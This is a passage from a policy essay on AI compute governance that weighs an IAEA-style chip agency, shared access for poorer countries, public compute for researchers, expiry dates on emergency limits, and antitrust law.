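Shared international control could keep one country from using chip limits against its rivals. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report their use to their owners and the agency. Member states would agree on limits and make them law in each country, and the agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved. How members would settle disagreements remains unsolved. Giving every member a veto would let one country block a necessary limit, but powerful countries may refuse to join if a majority can overrule them.

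Sharing access would make limits more acceptable to countries with few chips of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of existing capacity for poorer countries at subsidized prices, and giving defensive tools, such as AI for cybersecurity, to many users. But a data center's owner, or the government of the country it is in, can end other countries' access. A legal right to access would help, provided courts could enforce it within weeks rather than the more than six years that the St. Louis railroads waited.

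Public compute would give universities and independent safety researchers chips that no AI company controls. A Stanford report quoted by the Atlantic Council found that academics who have any AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. At recent data center costs, a government could own 1% of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025 for roughly $1.1–1.5 billion a year. To keep that share while the world's stock tripled each year, it would have to triple its holdings too, and in a shortage its purchases would leave fewer chips for other small buyers. The government would also gain more power over research, because it would choose who could use its chips. Public researchers could check the labs' safety claims but couldn't make the labs act on what they found.

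Expiry dates would force lawmakers to justify emergency powers again. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the controls at least once a year, alongside judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers. But with an expiry date, companies would know when they could use any chips they had stored, and deadlocked lawmakers could let a limit lapse just as AI was becoming more dangerous. With Buterin's weekly signatures, by contrast, the chips stop if nobody acts. Ending a limit only after AI passed specific safety tests would avoid both problems with expiry dates, but someone would have to decide whether it had passed, and the agency that enforced the limit might not want to give up its powers.

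Antitrust law could stop the largest chip owners from using a government limit to shut out competitors, for example by buying up the remaining supply or favoring their own labs. But it does little to restrain a government that controls the chips itself. Antitrust law could also hinder a pause, because an agreement among rival labs to train fewer models closely resembles a cartel restricting output. Lawmakers could exempt genuine safety agreements, but regulators would then have to distinguish them from collusion, and much of the evidence would come from the companies that stood to profit.
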